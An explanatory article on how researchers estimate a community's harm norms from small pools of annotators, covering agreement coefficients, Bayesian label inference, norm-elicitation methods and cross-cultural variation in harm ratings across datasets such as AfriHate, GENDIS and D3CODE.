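# How to estimate a community's harm norms from a small number of annotators

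## What is a local harm label, and why do so few people supply it?

A harm label records whether someone judged a text, an image or an exchange with a chatbot to be harmful. Researchers and companies collect thousands of these labels to train classifiers, which sort new material into the same categories, and to test whether language models refuse the requests they should. A *local* harm label records whether an item is harmful by the standards of one particular community. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hate-speech datasets in 15 African languages, illustrates why such labels are needed. The word *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a label on a post containing it is hard to interpret without knowing whose standard was applied. A standard that members of a community share is called a harm norm, and it may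 differ from any one member's own view.

### From a pile of posts to a label

A team first needs items to label, which are single texts, images or exchanges. Harmful items are rare in ordinary traffic. Trained native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets, representative of one day on Twitter, for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which estimated that 0.29% were hateful on average across languages. A team that sampled the same way and labeled 3,000 posts would find about nine hateful ones.

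Most teams therefore search specifically for harmful items. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) did so for *ALTO*, a dataset of gender-based online abuse in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. They combined keyword searches on X with tiplines where community members forwarded posts, then used a model's uncertainty to help choose which items to label. About 42% of the items in their experiments count as abuse. The base rate is the share of harmful items in an unlabelled collection, and it depends heavily on how the team searched.

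Annotators then label the items. They read guidelines with definitions and examples, usually practise on a pilot batch, and then answer a fixed question about each item on their own. The question can have several steps. In *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a set of 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, annotators first decided whether a comment referred to gender and, if it did, whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. They saw each comment without the video or the surrounding thread.

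The team then combines the several answers to each item into one result, a step called aggregation, and uses the results. For instance, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used the labels in *AfriGuard*, which covers ten African languages, to train guard models, which are filters that classify a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. Errors in the labels can carry over into the filter. If the team also tests the filter against the same labels, the test will not reveal those errors.

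### A pool of three

A community or language's pool is all the annotators available for it. Tulu, a Dravidian language of southern India, shows how small a pool can be. In *Overcoming Low-Resource Barriers in Tulu*, Anusha, Vikram and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 YouTube comments, many of them mixing Tulu with Kannada and English, and gave every comment to the same three people: two native speakers and a linguist with advanced command of the language. Each annotator chose one of four classes: not offensive, not Tulu, offensive without a target, or offensive with a target. The team dropped a comment as ambiguous when all three chose different classes. After filtering, 3,845 comments remained.

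The best classifier matched the majority label 82% of the time, on comments where at least two of three people had agreed. Some of the hard cases depend on tone. One commenter calls the acting in a comedy scene "a bomb", which could be admiration or scorn, and a guideline about explicit offensive cues can't settle which one was meant.

Pools of this size are common. Seven of the 15 *AfriHate* languages had three annotators in total, among them Hausa and Zulu, which have tens of millions of speakers. *GENDIS* had three per country. *ALTO* had two per language, plus an expert who settled their disagreements. Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found four native speakers for *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, which labels half-minute segments of Punjabi songs, but only 158 of the 2,396 segments were judged by all four. Each of the other 2,238 segments, 93% of the dataset, has a label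 from only one person.

### Why the pools stay small

Researchers who need English labels can hire strangers through crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Muhammad and colleagues could not find annotators for African languages there, so they recruited and trained native speakers themselves, with a lead for each language. The *GENDIS* team recruited through professional networks and concedes that this may have biased the selection.

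Each additional annotator raises the cost of labeling. Three annotators reading 3,200 comments make 9,600 judgments for one country, and a fourth would add another 3,200. *AfriGuard* employed 30 annotators and ten language coordinators, a large team by the standards of this field, but still had only three annotators per language.

The material also harms annotators. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of people who do this kind of work, lists secondary trauma, emotional burnout and post-traumatic stress among the documented effects. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators trauma training before they started, and the *AfriHate* annotators could quit at any time. A team may decide for good reasons that fewer people should read each abusive post. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, an audit of Hausa, Swahili and French resources, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) concluded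 that such limits have the greatest effect where pools are smallest, so the languages with the fewest annotators end up with the least-checked labels. Only six of the 25 language portions they examined included a figure for agreement between annotators in that language.

Labelling local harms takes local knowledge, so adding more outsiders would not solve the problem. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Twitter images in which community members recognised gang-related paraphernalia that specially trained social-work students had missed. Knowing the language may not be enough either. The *ALTO* team wanted native speakers from the region who were also women, since women are the main targets of the abuse it studied. Each such requirement is sensible but leaves fewer eligible annotators, and the team notes that its all-women pool leaves out the perspectives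 of other targets, such as LGBTQ+ people.

### Majority vote and agreement beyond chance

Annotators' answers are usually combined by majority vote, so the dataset records the answer that more than half of them gave. Three annotators answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority. With four annotators, or more than two possible answers, there may be no majority, and the team needs another rule. Kaur and colleagues labeled two-two ties "toxic" because they considered that the more conservative outcome. Koch and colleagues put comments without a majority into an "unsure" class and flagged them. Choosing such a rule means deciding which kind of mistake is worse, and a user who sees only the final labels will not know that anyone made this decision.

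Voting also discards the margin, since votes of three to none and two to one yield the same label. Wang and colleagues write that voting reduces ambiguity "at the expense of documenting disagreement". Researchers usually show how much annotators disagreed by reporting an agreement coefficient for the whole dataset.

The plain percentage of agreement would mislead. If nine posts in ten are harmless, two people who answer "harmless" without reading will agree every time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives figures for an English corpus of this kind, in which roughly one post in ten is hateful: annotators agreed fully on 75% of items, yet the chance-corrected coefficient was only 0.28. Fleiss' kappa, which *Word Similarity Datasets for Indian Languages* (2026) describes as agreement over and above what chance would produce, works for any fixed number of annotators:

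$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over items. $P_e$ is the share that would agree if everyone answered at random, with "harmful" and "not harmful" as frequent as in the real data. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

In an example with ten items and three annotators, the annotators are unanimous on six items, three harmful and three not, and split two to one on four, two in each direction. On a unanimous item all three pairs of annotators agree, so the item scores 1. On a split item only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. So $P_o = (6 + 4/3)/10 = 0.73$. Half of the 30 answers are "harmful", so $P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and kappa is 0.47.

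If the six unanimous items are all harmless and each of the four split items has a single vote for "harmful", $P_o$ is still 0.73. But only four of the 30 answers are now "harmful", so $P_e$ rises to 0.77 and kappa drops to −0.15. Something like this happened in the Punjabi dataset, where kappa was 0.84 for profanity and −0.0016 for casteism. One annotator ticked "casteism" on one segment, once in 632 judgments, and that alone produces the negative kappa, so it doesn't show a collapse of agreement.

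Krippendorff's alpha follows much the same logic as Fleiss' kappa and can also handle missing answers. The version of kappa in *AfriHate* treats chance differently. It assumes that a guesser picks every answer equally often, whatever the data look like, so on the ten mostly harmless items above it would give 0.47 where Fleiss' kappa gives −0.15. The *AfriHate* range of 0.46 to 0.81 is therefore not directly comparable with the *ALTO* alphas of 0.40 to 0.66, although Zhang and colleagues set them side by side.

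### What a low coefficient leaves open

If a team gets the first result, a kappa of 0.47, from annotators A, B and C, at least three different situations could have produced it.

| Cause | The four split items | Kappa | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | C dissents on all four, having skimmed them | 0.47 | Retrain C, or give C's answers less weight |
| Unclear items | A, B and C take turns dissenting, on remarks that could be praise or mockery | 0.47 | Rewrite the guidelines or supply context |
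| Different norms | C alone finds two jokes about religion harmful, and two insults between friends harmless | 0.47 | Find out whether others share C's standard |

The formula uses only the number of votes on each side, so the coefficient is the same in every row. The individual answers help somewhat, because they show whether the dissenter is always the same person. But with only four items, they can't show whether C was careless or has a different norm, because an apparent theme in C's answers could easily be coincidence.

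Teams that found a cause for disagreement had to look beyond the agreement score. Zhang and colleagues met their annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements, and discovered that the guidelines did not properly cover posts that attack men with slurs for women. They changed the rule and had the earlier items relabelled. Onuoha and colleagues discuss a Kenyan dataset with a kappa of just 0.13, in which local fact-checkers had to grade passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. They blame the categories rather than the annotators. That seems plausible because the annotators were local fact-checkers, but the score alone is equally consistent with careless work.

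The *GENDIS* results are harder to interpret. With the same guidelines in each country, alpha for judging comments negative, positive or neutral was 0.83 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.49 in Nigeria. For 362 comments, a majority of annotators judged the comment to be about gender but no two agreed on its stance. Of these, 306 were Nigerian. Typical cases are short phrases such as "man must hustle", which one reader takes as a description and another as a rule for men. Koch and colleagues treat these splits as real ambiguity about norms, but they also say that the panels did not cover every language in the sample and were too small to link disagreement to any annotator characteristic.

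High agreement needs the same caution. *AfriGuard* reports an average kappa of 0.985 for safe-or-unsafe labels, but that figure comes after the team told annotators in languages with low agreement about the problem and asked them to review their work. The prompts were also fairly clear-cut, since a language model had written them to be either safe or unsafe. Anusha and colleagues report an alpha of 0.984 for Tulu but do not say whether they calculated it before or after removing the comments with three different labels.

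### Bayes' rule with one annotator and one item

Agreement coefficients describe a whole dataset. Judging how much to believe an answer about a single item requires Bayes' rule, which combines a label's probability before the answer (the prior) with what the annotator said to give its probability afterward (the posterior).

Imagine an annotator who says "harmful" about 80% of the items that really are harmful by the community's norm, and also, mistakenly, about 10% of those that are not. Let $b$ be the base rate, which serves as the prior. After the annotator says "harmful", the posterior is

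$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{“harmful”}) = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)}$$

In the Punjabi song dataset, 29% of segments are labeled "toxic". At that base rate, the posterior probability that a flagged segment is toxic is 77%. Among ordinary tweets, only 0.29% are hateful, or 29 in 10,000. The same annotator would flag about 23 of those 29, along with about 997 of the 9,971 harmless tweets. Only 23 of some 1,020 flags would be correct, so the posterior is about 2%. If the annotator wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless tweets, the posterior would rise to 19%.

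The calculation is shorter with odds. This annotator is eight times as likely to answer "harmful" when the item is harmful as when it is not (0.8 against 0.1), so that answer multiplies the odds of harm by eight. An answer of "not harmful" multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

Suppose three such annotators judge an item and split two to one for "harmful". If they make mistakes independently, the odds that the item is harmful rise by a factor of 8 × 8 × 0.22, or about 14. A majority vote labels the item "harmful" whatever the base rate, but the probability that it is harmful is about 85% if the base rate is 29% and about 4% if the base rate is 0.29%.

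The calculation assumes that we know how often each annotator is right. Teams normally measure this by comparing annotators' labels with an expert's answers, which a community with three annotators seldom has. The calculation also assumes that the community has a single norm, but the third annotator may be reporting a different one. Because the dataset has only one column for the label, someone still has to decide which label to record.

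## What should annotators be asked: their own view or their community's norm?

When two annotators call a post harmful and a third does not, the third may have made a mistake or may have interpreted the question differently. "Is this harmful?" can plausibly be read in at least four ways, and many datasets store the answers to all of them in a single column.

### Four questions about one post

Suppose someone comments on a wedding video: "Her sister is thirty-two and still in her father's house. Who would take her now?" One annotator considering the comment is a fifty-year-old woman who has long been married.

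| Question | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does this harm you? | No | It has nothing to do with her life |
| Do you think it is wrong? | Yes | She finds it cruel to shame a woman in public |
| Would most people here call it harmful? | No | In her town, relatives say such things at every wedding |
| Does it break this written policy? | Yes | The platform's rules forbid demeaning people for their marital status |

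All four answers are honest. An unmarried colleague of thirty-two might differ only in saying that the comment hurts her. If the guidelines ask only whether the comment is harmful, the older woman may answer no for her town, while her colleague answers yes for herself. The dataset then shows a disagreement between two people who see the comment in nearly the same way.

Asking annotators whether a post is offensive is different from asking whether it should be removed. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, asked American annotators about YouTube comments on political news. Of the general comments that each group found offensive, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to ban 23%, and Independents 17%. A team that removed everything its annotators called offensive would delete far more than they wanted. *Epistemic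 Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which two linguistics students were asked, "Would you remove this document?" They could also write down what harm might follow from keeping the text and from removing it. They agreed on 85% of 500 sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. The sample favoured sentences on which automatic filters disagreed, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the new wording made the task easier.

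### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of running an annotation project in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive projects invite annotators to use their own beliefs, much as a survey does. Prescriptive projects tell annotators to set those beliefs aside and apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how opinions on hate speech vary needs descriptive data, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive data. If a team doesn't choose between the two approaches, its labels won't serve either purpose well.

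Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a kappa of 0.20. The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The control group answered the second question with only a short definition and reached 0.15. Its members also disagreed with one another on much the same posts as members of the first group did. Apparently, annotators who know that criteria exist but don't receive them in detail fall back on their own views.

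In a prescriptive project, a low agreement coefficient is a problem to fix, because someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. In a descriptive project, it may be a finding that the annotators' views differ.

Neither approach gives a small team a local harm norm directly. A kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people could follow the same instructions, but not that any community shares the standard in them. Whoever writes the instructions has to know the norm already. Descriptive annotation needs many people, because three annotators who report their own feelings only describe themselves. Röttger and colleagues say it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and cite a study in which 641 people labelled just 15 examples.

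Annotators can instead be asked what most people in their community would say. A fluent speaker can report that a word is rude without polling the country, and an annotator who knows a community well may be able to report its harm norm in the same way. But the annotator is then making a claim about other people, which can be wrong.

### Harm to self and harm to others

Annotators answer differently when asked about other people's views instead of their own. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues showed 637 annotators AI-generated images with their prompts, about 50 pairs each. For each pair, the annotators answered "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on a scale from 0 to 4.

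Every demographic group gave higher scores for others than for themselves. Men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. The gap was widest among Latinx annotators, at 0.39, and narrowest among Black annotators, at 0.14. Mixing the two questions in one dataset could therefore reverse a comparison between groups. If the men had answered for others and the women for themselves, the men would have looked more sensitive, although women scored higher on both questions.

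The study recommends that safety tasks keep harm to self and harm to others apart. It also points out that its own design, like most, failed to tell annotators who "others" were, so one person may have pictured the general public and another a vulnerable minority. The question about harm to others also, strictly speaking, asks annotators to predict other people's ratings, and an image that most viewers would rate as harmless can still harm someone.

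The study does not settle which question produces more agreement. Its text describes the ratings of harm to self as more consistent, but its scores show more agreement on harm to others (0.658) than on harm to self (0.568).

### Norms as shared expectations

"Would most people here call it harmful?" is a question about a social norm. A review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow if they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think everyone ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Someone who refrains from mocking the dead only where the neighbours also refrain and would disapprove is following a social norm, while someone who would never do it, whatever the neighbours thought, has a moral conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia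 of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a related view of norms as self-fulfilling expectations, in which people who expect conformity conform, and so confirm the expectation.

A norm can therefore survive after most members have stopped believing in it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller, summarised in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 132 Princeton students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. According to the summary in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found in 2020 that most Saudi men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) lists further cases in climate policy, classroom participation and racial attitudes, and notes that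 such norms can collapse suddenly once people discover how widespread the private dissent is.

For harm labels, this means an entire pool of annotators can give one answer about themselves and the opposite answer about their community. Three Saudi annotators judging a husband's post that celebrates his wife's first day at work might all approve of it and still report that most men would object. A filter trained on the reported norm would then help enforce a standard that few people hold. But a label based on private views would miss the hostility the couple might fear from their neighbours. A team needs both answers to see the gap and decide how to handle it, because all three annotators may share the same misjudgment of the norm.

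### Paying people to match each other

One method economists use to elicit norms discourages people from reporting their own opinions. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) defines social norms as collective perceptions of how appropriate different actions are. Its 199 participants read about someone dividing $10 with a stranger and rated each possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then picked one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to each participant whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. Participants therefore did best by predicting what others would say, even if they disagreed with it.

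Krupka and Weber scored the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. When the person started with all $10 and gave away $2, 35% of participants chose the lowest rating, 51% the next, 10% the next and 4% the highest. The mean is

$$0.35(-1) + 0.51\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + 0.10\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + 0.04(1) \approx -0.45,$$

or −0.44 before the percentages are rounded. In another version both people started with $5, and the person reached the same $8 and $2 by taking $3. That scored −0.67. The money ended up in the same hands, but participants recognised a stricter norm against taking than against giving little.

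The task adapts easily to harm labels. Annotators would rate how appropriate it is to post a given comment in a particular setting, and earn a bonus for matching the others. But the method works only if a norm exists and people rely on it when they try to match. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral category because participants could have converged on the middle of the scale without thinking about the norm. In a pool of three, the annotators may find other shortcuts. If two of them notice that the third flags every swear word, they can earn the bonus by flagging swear words too. Matching against a separate group of community members would reduce this risk, but a small pool may not have enough people to form one.

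### How well do people predict each other?

Another approach is vicarious annotation, in which annotators predict how members of a group they do not belong to would label each item. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) defines the result as a table with one row per item and one column per outside annotator, where each cell contains that annotator's prediction for the item.

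Weerasooriya and colleagues tested such predictions on 2,310 comments. About 20 people judged each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. They said whether the comment offended them and predicted how members of the other two groups would judge it. The table below gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels corrected for chance, on the general political comments. The middle column compares a group's own labels with those of the group it was predicting, and the right-hand column compares its predictions with that other group's labels.

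| Who predicted whom | Own labels | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The predictions hardly helped. Democrats' own reactions were about as good a guide to what offends Republicans as their guesses about Republicans were, and Independents' own reactions were a slightly better guide than their guesses.

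The predictions mostly failed on comments about guns and abortion, with kappas between −0.05 and 0.18. On abortion, Independents and Republicans agreed fairly well about which comments would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57, but their predictions had kappas of 0.00 and −0.05 with what Democrats actually found offensive. The two groups seem to have shared a mistaken picture of Democrats, and a team that checked only whether its annotators agreed would have trusted their predictions.

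Members of a local pool have an easier task, because they predict their own community. Krupka and Weber's participants did this well where the norm was clear. In the version where one person started with all the money, 82% picked the most common rating for keeping everything and 83% did for an equal split, but only 39% to 43% did for giving away $7 or more. The students in the drinking study also judged their own group, but they erred in a consistent direction. The two results are compatible, because Krupka and Weber's participants predicted what others would say about a public standard, while the students estimated how others privately felt. Annotators may be better at predicting what others would say. How accurately they predict their own community's harm labels is unknown, because none of these experiments tested it.

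### When a minority knows more

Sometimes the majority is wrong because only a few people know a relevant fact. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. The paper proposes asking everyone for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

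For a yes-or-no question with $K$ annotators, the rule compares two averages, a form that *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) also uses. Let $x_i$ be 1 if annotator $i$ says yes and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i$ be the share of yes answers that annotator $i$ predicts. The rule selects yes if

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i x_i > \frac{1}{K}\sum_i q_i.$$

Suppose a post calls a family "river people". Older residents know the phrase as an ethnic insult, while younger ones think it describes where the family lives. Six of ten annotators say it is not an insult and predict that 10% of annotators will call it one. The other four say it is an insult but predict 30%, because they know that meaning is fading. The average prediction is (6 × 10% + 4 × 30%)/10 = 18%. The actual share is 40%, which is higher than predicted, so the rule selects "insult" where a majority vote would not.

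Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The questions all had checkable answers, and each study had between 20 and 51 respondents. With three annotators, a single mistake can change the rule's result. If A and B say "not an insult" and predict that 10% will say "insult", while C clicks "insult" by accident and predicts 50%, the average prediction is 23%. The actual share is 33%, which is higher than predicted, so the rule overturns the majority and picks "insult".

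The rule is also better suited to facts about local meaning than to personal views. If a survey asks Saudi men whether they themselves support women working, "yes" will be more popular than they predicted, and the rule will select it. That result reveals a hidden private majority, which an ordinary count would also have found, but not the norm the men believe they live under.

### Who counts as a member?

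Annotators can't say what "most people here" think until the team decides who "here" includes. Nationality is easy to verify but often too broad, as the case of *Aboki* in Nigeria shows. Language is the usual substitute. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic Reddit comments, had three fluent or native speakers label each comment. Fluent speakers can understand the text, but Swahili and French are each spoken in several countries, and someone who emigrated twenty years ago may report a norm that has since changed. Requiring annotators to be current residents would exclude such emigrants, but it would also exclude refugees who may be among the main targets of the abuse.

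Annotators' answers also depend on traits that aren't part of how the community is defined. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of harm ratings, the strongest predictors of a high rating were experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media. More educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ratings. If that pattern holds elsewhere, recruiting through professional networks, as *GENDIS* did, could unintentionally lower the measured level of harm.

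Teams can also recruit from the group that a post targets. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues had three American pools rate 25,500 news comments: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators, and a control pool who identified as neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool. The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The control pool was less likely than the LGBTQ pool to label a comment an insult, but slightly more likely than the African American pool. The gap was widest for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

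The pools differed more on individual comments than these averages suggest. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's mean toxicity rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' means were identical. With only five ratings per pool, some of the one-point gaps must be due to chance, but chance alone would not explain why the comments with these gaps mentioned an identity more often.

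Belonging to a group doesn't always make annotators more sensitive to content about it. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, one image was generated from a prompt containing the n-word. Every Black annotator who rated it called it safe, and every non-Black annotator called it unsafe. Women rated images as more harmful than men did, but the difference was nearly the same without the sexual and gender-related images, so being the subject of an image can't explain it.

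The question should determine who annotates. Only the people a post targets can say whether it harms them, while any trained reader can apply a written policy. An annotator reporting a norm needs to know the community, and being personally at risk may matter less. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, elicited norms about dividing money from the person who divides it, the person who receives it and uninvolved bystanders, and found that the role made no difference. This may not carry over to abuse, because the roles in a game are temporary. If the community's norm tolerates abuse of a minority, accurate informants will report that most people would call an abusive post harmless. A team that wants the minority's judgment has to ask for it separately and label it as such.

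### Why consensus models need questions about shared knowledge

The surprisingly popular rule works on a single question but needs many respondents, whereas a small pool has few annotators and thousands of items. Cultural consensus theory, a family of models that infers a community's answers from agreement between annotators, suits a small pool better because it draws on data from many questions, as Prelec and colleagues note of such methods. But it assumes that the questions have shared answers.

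Suppose A, B and C answer "Does this offend you?" about 20 jokes on religion. C is devout and differs from the others on ten of them. A consensus model would estimate that C often does not know the answer and would give C's judgments less weight. That estimate is meaningless because each person's reply is correct for that person, so there is no common list of answers to know. Individual preferences call for a model that describes how people vary instead.

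If the question is instead "Would most adults in this town call this joke harmful?", the same ten differences suggest that at least one annotator is mistaken about the town, unless the town has more than one norm. The wording has to name the community and the setting, and some annotators will still give their own opinions, as Röttger and colleagues' control group did. Asking for both answers on a sample of items gives a rough check on this. An annotator whose own view matches the reported norm on every item may be a typical member of the community, or may have missed the difference between the two questions.

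## How much do harm judgments differ between and within cultures?

Three annotators can't show whether one who disagrees is unusual or holds a view that many others in the community share. With hundreds of annotators per country, researchers can measure how much people within a country differ, and therefore how much any three of them are likely to reveal about the rest.

### The same comments in 21 countries

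In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate 4,554 English comments from existing toxicity datasets. Each participant rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and every comment received at least three ratings from each region. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest relied on their own understanding. The team removed anyone who failed one of five control questions about plainly harmless comments, so gross carelessness should account for little of the disagreement.

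*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, reports average scores on a scale from 0 to 4 of 1.19 for participants from Arab countries and 1.13 for Latin Americans. The lowest averages, both 0.80, came from Oceania and from a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional effect remained after controlling for age, gender or socio-economic status. The definition reduced the differences somewhat, but they remained significant.

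Chance therefore doesn't explain the regional differences, but they are small. The strictest and most lenient regions are 0.39 points apart, while the standard deviation of ratings within those regions is between 1.19 and 1.48. Some of that spread is due to the comments, which range from harmless to vile.

The regional averages also hide differences between neighbouring countries. Participants from Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2, and those from China below 0.6. The Chinese result could reflect a national norm, but Davani and colleagues do not rule out that it is an artefact of the sample. Two-thirds of the Chinese participants were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country. South Korea had only 43 participants and Qatar 57.

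The study may also underestimate how much cultures differ. All participants reported a high level of English and belonged to an online survey pool, so those from different countries may resemble each other more than their compatriots do. The comments were in English and probably contained few insults or political references specific to one region. A comparison based on such comments would miss a case like *Aboki* in Nigeria.

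### Why most disagreement can lie inside each country

Two countries can differ on average even though their members disagree mostly with their own compatriots. Suppose 60% of people in country A consider a certain joke harmful, and 40% of people in country B do. A survey large enough to detect the difference would correctly report that A is stricter. To see how much of the disagreement the border explains, score each "harmful" as 1 and each "not harmful" as 0, and take equal numbers from each country. The overall average is 0.5, and the variance of all the answers is

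$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

Each country's average lies 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Within each country the variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Differences between countries therefore account for 4% of the total variance, and the other 96% comes from disagreement among people in the same country.

Two people drawn at random from country A agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, as do two people from country B. If one comes from each country, the probability is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Sharing a nationality therefore raises the chance of agreement by four percentage points.

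Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variation in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to differences between countries and 0.7% to differences between regions. In *D3CODE*, they also measured how well the members of each region agreed with each other and with people from other regions. Reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across them. The ratio of within-region to cross-region reliability was highest for sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36. It was 1.00 for the region containing China and Japan, whose members agreed with outsiders as well as they did with each other.

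These figures are low partly because the team chose half of the comments from cases that earlier annotators had disagreed on. A sample with more obvious slurs and more harmless small talk would produce higher agreement everywhere.

### Dividing the variation between items, people and cultures

A rating can be high because the comment is vile, because the annotator is strict, or because this annotator reacted strongly to this comment. Statisticians separate these causes with a multilevel model, which estimates a typical level for every item and every annotator at once. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, start from

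$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

$H_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s rating of item $j$, and $\beta_0$ is the overall average. $u_i$ is how much stricter or more lenient annotator $i$ is than average, $v_j$ is how much worse item $j$ is than average, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. Saakyan and colleagues then add the annotator's cultural zone and check how much the variance of $u_i$ shrinks, which would fall to zero if differences in strictness were purely cultural.

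The zones come from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey and by their history and religion. Geography plays little part, so the Philippines shares a zone with Guatemala. In a literature search that returned 1,062 candidate records, Saakyan and colleagues found only eight safety datasets that reported both their annotators' demographics and geographic background.

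Across the eight, cultural zones reduced the variance between annotators by about 5% on average, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity together. In six datasets zones still improved the predictions after the model had taken those demographics into account. The 5% refers only to the part of the variation that lies between annotators. For three of the datasets, dividing each variance estimate by the total gives culture's share of the whole:

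| Dataset | Item | Annotator | Of which cultural zone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE: offensive comments | 22% | 22% | 1% | 56% |
| CREHate: hateful posts | 53% | 7% | under 0.1% | 41% |
| CulturalFrames: stereotypes in AI-generated images | 11% | 40% | 7% | 49% |

The three rows are only roughly comparable. CREHate and CulturalFrames use yes-or-no ratings, for which the model sets the size of the remainder by convention. CREHate's annotators came from five countries that fall into two zones, which limits how much cultural variation the data can show. In CulturalFrames, each culture rated its own images, so part of the apparent cultural effect may come from the images. The item shares also depend on how the items were selected. *D3CODE* favoured divisive comments, which makes its items more alike and shrinks the item share.

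For *D3CODE*, Saakyan and colleagues put the annotator share at 22%, well below the 39.5% that Davani and colleagues calculated from the same collection. The two teams used different models, and Saakyan and colleagues also included the topic of each comment and had slightly fewer annotators. These differences may not fully explain so large a gap, so the best estimate of the individual share is a range from a fifth to two-fifths. Both figures are many times the cultural share.

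The remainder is the largest part in two of the three rows, and not all of it is noise. It includes slips and moods, but also people's considered reactions to particular comments. To separate these, researchers would need to have the same people rate the same items twice. The remainder also includes cultural differences that apply only to some items. If people in one country are a point stricter than others about blasphemy and a point more lenient about swearing, their average strictness is the same as everyone else's, so the model shows no cultural effect.

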